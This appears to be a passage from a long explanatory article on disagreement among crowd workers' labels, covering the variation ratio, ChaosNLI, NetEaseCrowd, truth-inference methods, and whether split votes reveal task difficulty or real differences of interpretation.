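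Four tasks that Nie and colleagues use as illustrations had exactly the same 3–2 split originally, and so the same v of 0.4.

| What the workers had to judge | Original votes | New votes | New v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person gliding with a parachute is falling to safety | 3 true, 2 neither | 50 true, 50 neither | 0.50 |
| Whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music | 3 true, 2 neither | 93 neither, 7 true | 0.07 |
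| Whether some men in a bar failed to appreciate a woman's figure | 3 false, 2 neither | 56 false, 44 neither | 0.44 |
| Whether a man cocking his pistols is preparing to fire them | 3 neither, 2 true | 94 true, 5 neither, 1 false | 0.06 |

Two of the tasks really were divisive, but on the other two, nearly all the new workers chose the answer that had originally lost. Chance could explain these reversals, though a pool split 93–7 would give the less popular answer at least three votes out of five only about 0.3% of the time. The researchers chose these examples from thousands of tasks, so some rare cases are to be expected. The new workers had also passed stricter tests and read different instructions, which could have changed their answers.

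Unanimous votes can also hide disagreement. In a pilot study, the researchers collected 50 votes on each of 100 SNLI tasks where all five original votes had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI tasks with close votes. The original five votes had therefore separated the two groups correctly but missed all the disagreement on the unanimous tasks.

Even 100 votes do not always settle which answer is most popular. Nie and colleagues had a new group of 100 workers vote on 200 tasks from each dataset. The two groups had the same majority answer on 97% of the αNLI tasks, 94% of the SNLI tasks and 86% of the MNLI tasks. When workers are almost evenly divided, which answer wins is close to arbitrary, and the size of the split is more stable.

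Researchers still use the 100-vote distributions as a reference for AI models. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares these distributions with the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses the SNLI and MNLI parts in work on training models with ambiguous labels.

### More tasks or more workers per task?

Few requesters can afford 100 votes on every task. With a budget of 1,000 votes, they could collect 100 votes on each of 10 tasks, two votes on each of 500 tasks, or anything in between. The best choice depends on what they want to know.

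For a fixed total number of votes, collecting a few votes on many tasks is the best way to estimate average disagreement across a large dataset. In a hypothetical dataset where workers are unanimous on half the tasks and evenly divided between two answers on the other half, the true average pairwise disagreement is 0.25. With three votes on each of 333 tasks, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.018. With ten votes on each of 100 tasks it is 0.026, and with 100 votes on each of ten tasks it is 0.079, because a sample of ten tasks may easily include too many or too few divisive ones. Only the 100-vote design measures disagreement on an individual task with much precision.

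A group at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology has studied the same trade-off, but to find out whether one AI model matches human votes better than another. They simulate human votes on a set of tasks, along with answers from two models. The first model's answers follow the same distribution as the human votes, and the second's have some random noise added. The researchers then look for the smallest number of votes needed to reliably identify the first model as better.

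Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that five to ten votes per task were too few for many ways of scoring models. When they scored models by how far each model's average rating was from the human average, even a test with 1,000 tasks needed at least 25 votes per task. Extra votes helped by making each average more stable. When they instead counted the tasks on which each model came closer to the humans, adding tasks helped more than adding votes, because a slightly more accurate average rarely changes which model is closer.

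In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to unordered labels, using settings taken from real data on toxic comments, chatbot safety and other subjects. For every dataset, 1,000 votes or fewer in total were enough by at least one scoring method, almost always with more than ten votes per task. Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise that benchmark designers should generally add tasks if they only want to check models against the majority answer, and add workers if they want to compare the full range of opinion.

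These simulations assume that votes are independent. In practice, one worker labels many tasks, and a worker who is quick to take offence will push many results in the same direction. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real votes and tracking who had cast them. In one of their datasets, DICES, the same 123 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. When the score was the average difference between the models' and humans' label shares, the best number of votes per conversation was 40 if the researchers ignored the workers' identities and 100 if they kept the same workers across conversations. In a dataset of toxic comments, which groups of workers had labelled in batches of 20, the best number rose from 9 to 20.

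The increase from 40 to 100 is approximate. Above ten votes, the researchers tested only multiples of 20, and they stopped at 100, so the best number could be higher still. With less noise in the worse model, the best number rose only from 80 to 100. The main comparison had a total budget of 1,000 votes, so 100 votes per conversation left just ten conversations. That may be enough to detect artificial noise spread evenly over all the tasks, but ten conversations cannot cover the many subjects on which a real chatbot might be unsafe. The best number also depended heavily on the score. For accuracy against the majority answer on the toxic comments, one vote per comment was best with either method, although keeping track of the workers raised the required budget from 500 votes to 2,500.

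Other researchers have found that a single vote per task can be the best use of money. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined how often two studies of the same AI systems would rank them in the same order. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. The paper did not test more than two ratings per document, so it does not contradict the finding that ten or more can be better for other purposes. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Christopher Lin, Mausam and Daniel Weld that also favoured labelling more examples once each, in this case for training data. A dataset with one vote per task may train a good model, but it can't be used to measure disagreement because the variation ratio of every task is 0.

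## What does the variation ratio show in NetEaseCrowd, a set of a million labelled tasks?

Most of the split votes examined so far come from datasets with a few thousand tasks at most. NetEaseCrowd has 6,016,319 votes from 2,413 workers on 999,799 tasks, or about six votes per task. Researchers at NetEase, a Chinese internet company, and the University of Science and Technology of China released it in March 2024. In *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) calculated the variation ratio of every task and took the results as a sign that the tasks were fairly difficult. The values they reported are impossible for tasks with three options. The dataset is still useful for studying disagreement because it includes a recorded truth for every task.

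### What the workers did

Every task offers three answers. In 72.7% of the tasks, workers look at three pictures of gestures and choose the one most different from the other two. They do the same with facial expressions in 13.5% of tasks and with faces in 9.1%. In the rest, they answer questions about details of facial features (2.4%), choose the most natural of three expressions (1.8%) or choose the best continuation of a piece of writing (0.5%).

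The project's notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *neteasecrowd-dataset*, include an example of the writing task. Workers read a passage from a Chinese story and choose the better of two continuations, or "undecided". The criteria are how informative, fluent, coherent and logical each continuation is. Careful workers could easily disagree about which is better or, in another task, about which expression looks natural. Questions about the odd one out usually have an intended answer, but they can be ambiguous too. If gestures A and B share a hand shape while B and C share an angle, either A or C could be the odd one out.

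NetEase's platform releases tasks in sets, each containing one type of task, and workers usually finish a set within a short time, such as a day. Wang and colleagues used only finished sets that had passed a manual quality inspection, and took at most 100 sets of each type, preferring the latest. If a task had more than ten votes, they kept ten at random. They withheld the pictures and texts because NetEase's clients may have rights to them.

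The platform had already inferred the true label for each task, partly with algorithms that combine the votes and partly through supervisors with expert knowledge. Many small datasets also have a recorded true label for every task, but in Wang and colleagues' comparison, no other dataset with more than 10,000 tasks does. The largest of the others, Sentiment, has 98,980 tasks but recorded true labels for only 1,000.

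### Values that three options cannot produce

The only answers in NetEaseCrowd are 0, 1 and 2, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models. With three options, the variation ratio cannot exceed two thirds, which it reaches only when the votes divide evenly. Yet Wang and colleagues write that "quite a lot of tasks" have a variation ratio "larger than 0.67". Rounding does not explain the higher values, because their chart of the variation ratios runs up to 0.9, which would require at least ten options.

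The chart also has an odd gap between the first two of its 17 values, 0 and 0.5. The dataset contains tasks on which four workers agree and one does not, which have a variation ratio of 0.2, so the chart should show values in between.

The researchers may have subtracted from one the share of the least popular answer that received any votes, instead of the share of the most popular answer. With up to ten votes per task, this mistake could produce exactly the 17 values on the chart. A 9–1 vote, for example, would appear at 0.9 instead of 0.1. A programmer could easily make this mistake by sorting the vote counts and taking the last one instead of the first. Wang and colleagues have not confirmed this explanation, but it fits the chart much better than rounding does.

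The first 100 rows on the Hugging Face page contain 15 complete tasks, all from one set of writing tasks. The table shows how the mistake would have changed their values.

| Votes | Number of tasks | Correct v | Value with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0–0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1–0 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5–2–0 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 6–2–1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 5–2–2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 5–3–1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
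| 4–3–2 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Eleven of the 15 tasks would appear above 0.67, although none has a true value above 0.56. The mistake would also make the 4–1 votes look more divided than the 4–3–2 votes, when they are much closer to unanimous. If this is what happened, the high values on the chart include many tasks on which workers largely agreed, and they are not evidence of difficulty.

### How many tasks could be evenly split?

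The accuracy of majority vote gives an upper limit on the number of tasks that really do have a variation ratio of two thirds. Majority vote matched the recorded truth on 92.7% of the tasks and missed it on 7.3%. When the votes divide evenly among three answers, majority vote has to choose one at random, so it will be right one time in three and wrong two times in three. If s is the share of tasks with an even three-way split, these tasks alone produce errors on (2/3)s of the dataset, and this cannot be more than the total:

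(2/3)s ≤ 0.073, so s ≤ 0.11

At most about 11% of the tasks, or 110,000, can therefore be evenly split, and the real share is probably well below that. It would be as high as 11% only if majority vote were right on every other task, but on one of the 4–3–2 tasks in the table, the recorded truth is the answer with three votes. A task also needs exactly three, six or nine votes to split evenly three ways, because Wang and colleagues kept no more than ten.

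The limit does not apply to milder disagreement. Majority vote can be right on a task that splits 4–3–2, so an accuracy of 92.7% is compatible with many split votes. That accuracy does suggest that the tasks were not unusually hard for the crowd as a whole. *Towards Long-term Annotators* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same team, reports that majority vote was right on an average of 79.6% of tasks across 22 other datasets. The comparison is rough because those datasets offer between two and ten options and their makers established the truth in different ways. NetEaseCrowd also excludes any sets that failed inspection, which may have removed some of the hardest or worst-labelled tasks.

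### What weighting the workers recovers

Wang and colleagues compared majority vote with ten methods of truth inference. Three well-known ones, Dawid–Skene, GLAD and ZenCrowd, estimate each worker's reliability from the votes themselves. The researchers ran every method on the whole dataset, then separately on each type of task, and then on each task set.

| Method | Whole dataset | Each task type separately | Each task set separately |
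|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 94.8% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| GLAD | 95.1% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| ZenCrowd | 95.3% | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The dataset's Hugging Face page lists 95.2% for Dawid–Skene alongside whole-dataset figures for the other three methods, but 95.2% matches a result from the separate runs on each set.

On the whole dataset, ZenCrowd matched the recorded truth on about 26,000 more tasks than majority vote did, making 36% fewer errors. Where ZenCrowd is right and the majority is wrong, it has given more weight to a minority of workers whom it estimates to be more reliable. Part of the disagreement therefore came from less reliable workers outvoting more reliable ones.

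The tasks may still have been hard. A skilled worker might notice a subtle difference between two gestures that less skilled workers miss, so the better workers can be outvoted on difficult tasks too. The comparison shows that differences between workers mattered, but not whether they came from carelessness or from a lack of skill that shows only on hard tasks.

More elaborate methods are not always better. Two of the ten methods did worse than majority vote on the whole dataset, and the weakest was right on only 88.0% of tasks. GLAD estimates the difficulty of each task as well as the ability of each worker, yet it did slightly worse than ZenCrowd, which does not estimate difficulty.

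Weighting improved accuracy more in NetEaseCrowd than it usually does. Across the 22 datasets in Liu and colleagues' paper, Dawid–Skene, GLAD and ZenCrowd averaged between 81.1% and 81.4% accuracy, removing less than a tenth of majority vote's errors. One likely reason for the larger gains in NetEaseCrowd is that a method has plenty of evidence about each worker's reliability, because workers cast an average of 2,493 votes each, compared with fewer than four in one of the older datasets.

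### The same worker can do much better or worse

A worker's reliability also varied from one task set to another. Wang and colleagues compared each worker's overall accuracy with their accuracy on each set and found gaps of more than 0.5. A worker who is right 90% of the time overall could therefore be right less than 40% of the time on a particular set, where guessing among three options would be right about 33% of the time.

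The researchers attribute this to abilities that change over time. For two workers who had each cast more than 50,000 votes, they found a moderate positive correlation, above 0.3, between accuracy on one set and accuracy on neighbouring sets. Gradual improvement or spells of tiredness or inattention would produce this pattern, but so would the platform releasing several hard sets in a row. A gap based on only a few votes could be due to chance.

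Changes in workers' reliability help to explain why ZenCrowd did best when it was run on each set separately. It could then give a worker a high weight on one set and a low weight on another, whereas a run on the whole dataset gives each worker a single weight. Majority vote stayed at 92.7% in every run because it uses only a task's own labels to decide the answer.

In another test, Wang and colleagues used only the latest quarter of the data. Majority vote was right on 93.5% of these tasks and ZenCrowd on 98.1%, so weighting removed about 70% of the errors. Workers may have been more consistent over this shorter period, or the mix of tasks may have been different.

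### A truth that depends on the votes

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the platform's recorded truth, which the platform derived partly from the votes. Wang and colleagues do not name the algorithm the platform used. If it weights workers much as ZenCrowd does, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and ZenCrowd's will be scored as correct. Some of ZenCrowd's advantage over majority vote may therefore come from this resemblance. The supervisors provide a more independent check, but the dataset does not show which answers they reviewed or changed.

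Every vote that differs from the recorded truth also counts as an error, whatever the reason for it. One of the 4–3–2 writing tasks has 2 as its recorded truth. If the codes 0, 1 and 2 follow the order of the example in the project's notes (first continuation, second continuation, "undecided"), the recorded answer is "undecided", and the five workers who preferred one of the continuations all count as wrong. Writing tasks make up only 0.5% of the dataset, so cases like this have little effect on the overall accuracy, but they show that a task can have a recorded truth even when its question has no right answer.

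### Votes that stop when workers agree

The platform set the number of votes on each task by rules meant to protect the quality of its labels. Wang and colleagues do not spell out these rules, but the 15 writing tasks suggest one. The platform may have collected three votes, then added two at a time until one answer was three votes ahead or the task had nine votes. All four tasks with three votes were unanimous, the three with five split 4–1, the two with seven split 5–2, and the six with nine were more divided. The times at which workers answered also fit this procedure. Other task sets may have followed different rules.

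Collecting extra votes only where the answer is in doubt is a sensible way to save money, but it makes the variation ratio harder to interpret. Even if workers were evenly divided between two answers, the first three votes would match a quarter of the time, and the platform would then stop with a variation ratio of 0. With nine votes, such a task would be unanimous only 0.4% of the time. Some of the unanimous tasks in NetEaseCrowd might therefore have shown disagreement if the platform had collected more votes.

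Under such a rule, the number of votes is a sign of disagreement. Comparing only tasks with the same number of votes is normally a good precaution, but here the platform would already have sorted those tasks by how divided the workers were.

The most direct test of difficulty would be to examine the tasks, either by asking experts to judge the three gestures without seeing the votes or by checking whether the pictures in tasks with divided votes were more alike. Outsiders cannot do either, because the dataset leaves out the pictures and texts. Liu and colleagues mention that production platforms can also hold advance estimates of difficulty. Researchers could use these to test whether tasks expected to be hard had higher variation ratios, but NetEaseCrowd does not include them. It does record the worker, task set, task type and time of each vote, so researchers can study how workers differ.

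## Do split votes show that a task is difficult?

NetEaseCrowd has a recorded truth for every task, but without the pictures nobody outside the company can check whether the tasks that divided workers were hard. Most requesters have only the votes, so they may infer difficulty from them. In *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2013) treat a majority close to 100% on a yes-or-no question as a sign of an easy task, and a majority close to 50% as a sign of a hard one. These correspond to a variation ratio v near 0 and near 0.5.

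They offer this only as a fallback for requesters who do not know the difficulty in advance. They mainly study how to estimate each worker's error rate from how often workers disagree with one another. The basic method assumes that a worker is equally likely to be wrong on every task, which did not fit their data. In each of their three datasets, everyone gave the same answer to some tasks, while on others only 52% of workers agreed. One dataset had 402 workers. If each were wrong 20% of the time regardless of the task, close to 80% would agree on every task. Something about the tasks must have affected how people voted.

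Joglekar and colleagues concluded that all workers make more mistakes on hard tasks. However, the questions in the dataset with 402 workers included "Is the image beautiful?", and people can disagree about that without anyone making a mistake. The researchers had no correct answers for this dataset, so they used the majority's and counted anyone with a minority view as wrong. The rule cannot fail under that convention, because the share of wrong votes is v by definition.

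A fairer check used a second dataset of 388 assignments from an online course, graded by both students and staff. The researchers reduced the grades to pass or fail and called an assignment easy if more than 90% of students agreed on it and hard otherwise. They then estimated the students' error rates separately for each kind. Before the split, some confidence intervals had contained the students' actual error rates less often than they should have, and after it the intervals became more reliable. This fits the idea that agreement reflects difficulty, but splitting the assignments also left fewer of each kind, which widens the intervals and makes them more likely to contain the right value.

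### When v matches the error rate

If a task has exactly one correct answer, v is a lower limit on the share of workers who got it wrong. The correct answer cannot have more votes than the most popular answer, so its share is at most 1 − v. The error rate equals v if the most popular answer is correct, but it can be much higher if that answer is wrong.

On a yes-or-no question with a large crowd, v therefore rises with the error rate until half the workers are wrong, and then falls.

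| Share of workers who are wrong | v | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | Correct |
| 30% | 0.30 | Correct |
| 50% | 0.50 | Tie |
| 70% | 0.30 | Wrong |
| 90% | 0.10 | Wrong |

Suppose a requester asks ten people whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and nine say yes. The capital is Canberra, so those nine are wrong, but v is only 0.1. An easy question that one person misread would also have a v of 0.1, so the rule would label both questions easy.

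If each of ten workers had an independent 20% chance of answering wrongly, nine or more would be wrong about four times in a million. This is much more likely when something about the question leads people to the same wrong answer. If 70% of the available workers believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, nine or more out of ten will say so about 15% of the time.

Even when a task has more than two options, wrong votes often gather on one tempting alternative. If they scattered instead, v could stay high on hard tasks. Jeong and Chung (2023), in *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing*, examined six public datasets and found that usually only one other answer came close to the correct one in popularity. In the Web dataset, which has five options per task, the top two answers received 80% of the votes, in a ratio of 2.4 to 1. The runner-up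 therefore got about 24%, and the other three averaged less than 7% each. Part of that gap is inevitable, since the runner-up is by definition the most popular of the four remaining answers. Still, a strong rival to the correct answer is common, and if it becomes attractive enough to get the most votes, making the task harder will lower v.

Matters of taste cause the opposite failure, a high v on an easy task. Ten people might split 5–5 on whether a photo of a sunset is beautiful, which gives the highest v possible for a yes-or-no question. Each person could answer in a second, and none would be wrong. The lower limit on errors does not apply because the question has no single correct answer.

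On a factual question, a high v therefore proves that many votes were wrong, but it does not show whether the task was hard or the workers were careless. The requester can conclude very little from a low v without another reason to trust the majority.

### A test with measured colours

To test how well votes reflect difficulty, researchers need tasks whose difficulty they can measure without asking anyone. Jeong and Chung could find no public dataset that recorded it, so they made their own. Each task showed a reference colour and six others, and workers had to choose the closest match. The researchers generated the colours at random and calculated each one's distance from the reference with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours are. The nearest colour was the correct answer, and the second nearest was the one workers were most likely to confuse with it. The smaller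 the difference between these two colours' distances from the reference, the harder the task. The researchers paid 200 workers on Mechanical Turk for an average of 19.5 votes on each of 1,000 tasks.

Jeong and Chung did not test v itself, because it mixes difficulty with guesswork. Suppose workers in a large crowd guess at random among the six colours a fifth of the time, and otherwise choose the correct colour 60% of the time and its closest rival 40% of the time. Then v will be about 0.49. Now suppose another large but less careful crowd guesses half the time on an easier task, and otherwise chooses the correct colour 90% of the time. Then v will be about 0.47. The two values are nearly the same, although the first task is much harder.

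The researchers instead used an algorithm to estimate, for each task, how often a worker who was not guessing would choose the correct colour over its closest rival. This figure runs from 0.5 for the hardest tasks to 1 for the easiest. They then compared the 50 tasks with the lowest estimates to the 50 with the highest. The tasks rated hard tended to have a smaller gap between the two colour distances. The algorithm used only the votes, so the votes must have contained information about difficulty.

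It is less clear how much information the votes carry. The comparison leaves out the 900 tasks between the two extremes, and the researchers do not report the correlation between the estimates and the measured distances. The result probably extends to v, at least roughly. If every task went to a similar mix of workers, guessing would affect v in much the same way for each task, and v would rank the tasks in nearly the same order as the algorithm did. But nobody has published a ranking by v for these tasks.

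Colour matching is also close to an ideal case for the rule. Every task had a correct answer by construction, and that answer did not depend on the workers' taste. Shared mistakes cannot have been widespread either, because the inferred answers came closer to the measured ones as the researchers used more votes per task. On a question like the one about Sydney, more votes would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

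### How much does logical structure explain?

Difficulty is harder to measure in language tasks because no formula gives the distance between two readings of a sentence. Researchers can still identify one aspect of difficulty, logical structure, without looking at votes. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, applied this idea to the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI tasks in ChaosNLI, each of which has 100 votes on whether a statement follows from a text.

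"Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, because replacing "dogs" with a broader term keeps the sentence true. "No dogs bark" implies that no puppies bark, but not that no animals bark, so the safe replacement is a narrower term. With "most dogs bark", neither replacement is safe in general. People often judge whether one statement implies another by asking whether the second describes the same situation in more general words. This shortcut works for "some", but it can give the wrong answer for "no" or "most". If workers often made this mistake, tasks containing "no" or "most" should have more divided votes.

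A program written for the study found no such word in 2,558 of the statements and at least one in the other 555. The statements that contained one attracted more disagreement. In a random pair with one statement of each kind, the one with the logical word would have the higher entropy about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no connection. Statisticians would call this a small effect. Part of it comes from the mix of datasets, since MNLI has both more disagreement and more of these words than SNLI. Within MNLI alone, statements with words like "no" and "few" had higher entropy than plain ones in only about 55% of such pairs.

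Choi estimated that logical words added about 0.03 bits of entropy, out of a maximum of 1.58, after controlling for the source of each task and the length and structure of its sentences. The difference between SNLI and MNLI was about eight times as large. In a second statistical model, better suited to a measure with a maximum, the effect of logical words was not distinguishable from zero.

The program also made mistakes, such as treating "little" in "little children" as a word of quantity. Choi checked 300 statements by hand and estimated that about 11% of the statements the program marked as containing a logical word did not contain one. If the mistakes were concentrated in the most divisive tasks, the real difference could be negligible. Choi therefore describes the connection as small and its size as uncertain.

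Logical structure was even less informative for single tasks. Sorting the statements into four logical types explained between 3.3% and 3.6% of the variation in entropy, and 20 more detailed features explained 5% in tasks held back for testing. Given one task from the more divided half of the dataset and one from the less divided half, a program using these features picked out the more divided one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a requester could not rely on it to find the tasks that will divide workers.

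This does not rule out other kinds of difficulty, such as the need for background knowledge. A pattern is also hard to detect in ChaosNLI, because its SNLI and MNLI tasks all had close votes to begin with. Adding tasks on which everyone had agreed might reveal a stronger one. But if split votes in these datasets mainly showed that people were confused by the logic, logical words should have been more strongly linked to disagreement. In the 333 tasks for which another dataset, VariErr, records which labels were errors, errors also did not make up a clearly larger share of the labels on statements with logical words.

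Simple features of a text are not much better at predicting disagreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested six of them on political texts: length, rare words, hedging, negation, pronouns with several possible meanings, and flaws such as misspellings. Only length had a detectable connection with disagreement among the human coders, who disagreed more about longer texts. The researchers suggest that disagreement depends on how a passage relates to the question. In one of their tasks, coders had to decide whether members of parliament were using emotive language. It was unclear whether routine thanks and praise counted, so careful coders could disagree even about a short, plain passage.

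### Tasks that are hard for models

If split votes mark tasks that are hard in themselves, AI models should also do worse on those tasks. Mickus and colleagues tested this in March 2025 with two pools of models that were small even by the standards of the time. One pool had 24 versions of BERT, an early language model, each with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the other had five models with about a billion parameters each. The researchers trained both pools to give the majority answer on SNLI or MNLI, then tested them on ChaosNLI.

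They used rank correlation to measure how well each sign of difficulty for the models matched the human variation ratio. Rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the tasks in exactly the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows four of the eleven signs they tested.

| Sign of difficulty for models | SNLI, BERT models | SNLI, larger models | MNLI, BERT models | MNLI, larger models |
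|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the models | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Average uncertainty of each model | 0.35 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Share of models that were wrong | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| How late in training models got it right | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Across all eleven, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.42 on SNLI and from −0.02 to 0.25 on MNLI. The human variation ratio and human entropy correlated with each other at about 0.9 or more, so choosing a different measure of human disagreement would have made little difference.

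Models failed more often on tasks where people disagreed. When an SNLI task that most models got wrong was paired with one that most got right, the task they got wrong had the higher human v in 67% to 72% of cases. On MNLI, the figure was 58% to 61%. Most models also failed some tasks on which people largely agreed, so a low v did not guarantee that a task was easy for a machine.

Even these modest figures may overstate the connection, because a model counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with the human majority. When people split almost evenly, the majority answer is close to arbitrary, as the repeat votes for ChaosNLI showed. A model that gives the other popular answer then counts as wrong, although it may have understood the text as well as anyone. This may be one reason why the measures in the last two rows of the table, which depend on the majority answer, have higher correlations than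 the others.

Training on a single answer could also have made the models too confident to reflect human doubt. Mickus and colleagues checked this with DynaSent, a dataset in which five workers labelled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. They trained some models on the majority answer and others on the full distribution of votes. For the larger models, training on the full distribution raised the correlation between average uncertainty and human entropy from 0.12 to 0.20, so the models' uncertainty was still a poor guide to which sentences had divided people.

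Nakamura and colleagues got a more positive result in September 2026. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and turned each study into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a speech presents climate change as a threat to security. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered using the same written instructions as the three researchers, who were doctoral students. For each study, the team chose the ten texts the models disagreed on most and the ten they disagreed on least, and gave these 20 texts to 10 to 13 crowd workers, for a total of 165 across all the studies.

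The workers' average entropy rose from 0.54 bits on the texts that divided the models least to 0.80 bits on those that divided them most. Their average Gini index rose from 0.24 to 0.38, roughly equivalent to v rising from 0.14 to 0.25. Workers also disagreed more on texts that had divided the three researchers, where their average Gini index was 0.37, compared with 0.27 where the researchers had been unanimous.

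### Why the two studies look so different

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers reported their results. An average can rise clearly from one group of texts to another even if the two groups overlap heavily. Nakamura and colleagues also calculated that a rise of 0.10 in the models' Gini index went with a rise of 0.034 in the workers'. The uncertainty they give for this estimate implies an ordinary correlation of about 0.43. That is close to the best SNLI figure in the earlier study, but about twice the SNLI figures for disagreement among models, which are the closest comparison.

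The choice of texts widened the gap further. Leaving out the middle of a range usually raises a correlation, because it removes the cases that are hardest to tell apart. If both kinds of disagreement followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 among the top and bottom tenths would correspond to only about 0.26 among all the texts. This estimate is rough because the scores do not follow a bell curve, and because about ten votes per text measure disagreement imprecisely, which tends to lower correlations. ChaosNLI, by contrast, largely lacks the clearest cases, which tends to make any connection look weaker.

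However, selection cannot be the whole explanation. Nakamura and colleagues also compared the models with the three researchers on all 1,400 texts. The models' average Gini index was about 0.08 where the researchers agreed and about 0.25 where they disagreed.

The models differed too. Mickus and colleagues used small classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can pick up patterns in the data that have nothing to do with what confuses a human reader. The models in the later study were mostly much larger and followed written instructions much as a person would. The later study contains some evidence that this matters. The researchers gave seven of the models 64 versions of the instructions and counted how often their answers changed. All but Mistral 7B, the oldest of the seven, changed their answers more on texts that had divided the researchers. Size alone does not explain the difference,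 since in the earlier study the larger models matched people better than the BERT models did on MNLI but worse on SNLI.

The later study also had no correct answers to compare against, so it measured how much the models disagreed, not how often they were wrong. A text that all 13 models got wrong in the same way would have counted as one of the clearest. Nakamura and colleagues interpret the shared disagreement as a sign of ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. The correlation is good evidence that split votes depend on the task and not only on careless workers. But it doesn't show whether a text has a correct answer that is hard to find or two reasonable answers.

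### Noise or information?

Researchers who work on truth inference usually assume that each task has one correct answer and treat votes for anything else as errors. The best argument for this is that a vote can look divided when the answer is nearly certain. Joglekar and colleagues give the example of five workers who split 3–2 on a yes-or-no question. The three who say yes are each wrong 40% of the time, and the two who say no are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the probabilities are proportional to

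yes: 0.6³ × 0.1² = 0.00216

no: 0.4³ × 0.9² = 0.05184

"No" is therefore 24 times as likely as "yes", so its probability is 96%. The variation ratio of 0.4 comes from unreliable workers, not from a difficult task or a real difference of opinion. The gains from weighting workers in NetEaseCrowd suggest that the approach also works outside textbook examples.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that many current labelling tasks do not suit the assumption of a single true answer. She accepts that assumption when the question is whether an image contains a bird, but thinks it makes less sense when the question is whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no as a reply to "Everything ok?" Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty had similarly argued in 2015 that annotators' answers can represent a range of reasonable interpretations. Plank cites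 research on sentence pairs that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all be right.

On this view, the success of truth inference does not prove its main assumption, that each question has one correct answer. An algorithm built to find one answer will return one even if two are defensible, and the result will count as a success if the dataset records only that answer. On the beauty question in Joglekar and colleagues' data, for example, the method treats a minority opinion about a photo as a worker's error, and nothing in its output would show that the worker had made no error.

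Researchers who agree with Plank also note that disagreement about sentence pairs persists when more people vote. This evidence is weaker than it may seem. If a fifth of the workers click at random, adding more workers from the same pool will not eliminate v, because a fifth of the new votes will also be random. Changing the task while keeping the same kind of worker provides more convincing evidence.

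Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their 14 studies, which asked whether memos from Cold War crises were mainly about an opponent's politics. They added clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, then randomly assigned workers to label the same 20 texts with either the old or the new version. The average Gini index was 0.42 among the 10 workers with the old instructions and 0.29 among the 12 with the new ones. Krippendorff's alpha for the three researchers, on the full set of 100 texts, rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The experiment was small, but much of the disagreement had come from the question. Carelessness cannot easily explain the results, because people clicking at random would have had no reason to agree more under better instructions.

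A supporter of truth inference could fairly reply that the memos help their case, since people moved closer to a single answer once the requester had explained what was wanted. The original votes would then be evidence of a fault in the instructions, and the right response was to fix it. This argument is weaker when the requester wants to know what people think, or when a stricter rule would no longer capture the idea behind the question. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

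Disagreement can also be informative when there is only one correct answer. Jeong and Chung trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, the collection that includes the blurred deer. They trained one version of each classifier on a single label per photo, and another on the two most popular answers and the share of workers who chose each. Using two answers raised accuracy on new photos from 76.5% to 80.6% for one classifier and from 77.6% to 79.2% for the other. The smaller gain could be due to chance, since accuracy varied by a similar amount between training runs. Although votes for "dog" on a photo of a deer are mistakes, a model may learn something from them about how alike the two animals can look.

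Plank acknowledges that some split votes come from lapses of attention, and she describes separating these errors from real variation as an important challenge that researchers have largely overlooked. She also objects to the common practice of discarding tasks with low agreement, because it wastes data and can make models worse. But her definition of human label variation covers only plausible differences, so someone has to decide which ones are plausible. The variation ratio cannot show which ones are, because careless and considered votes count equally in it.

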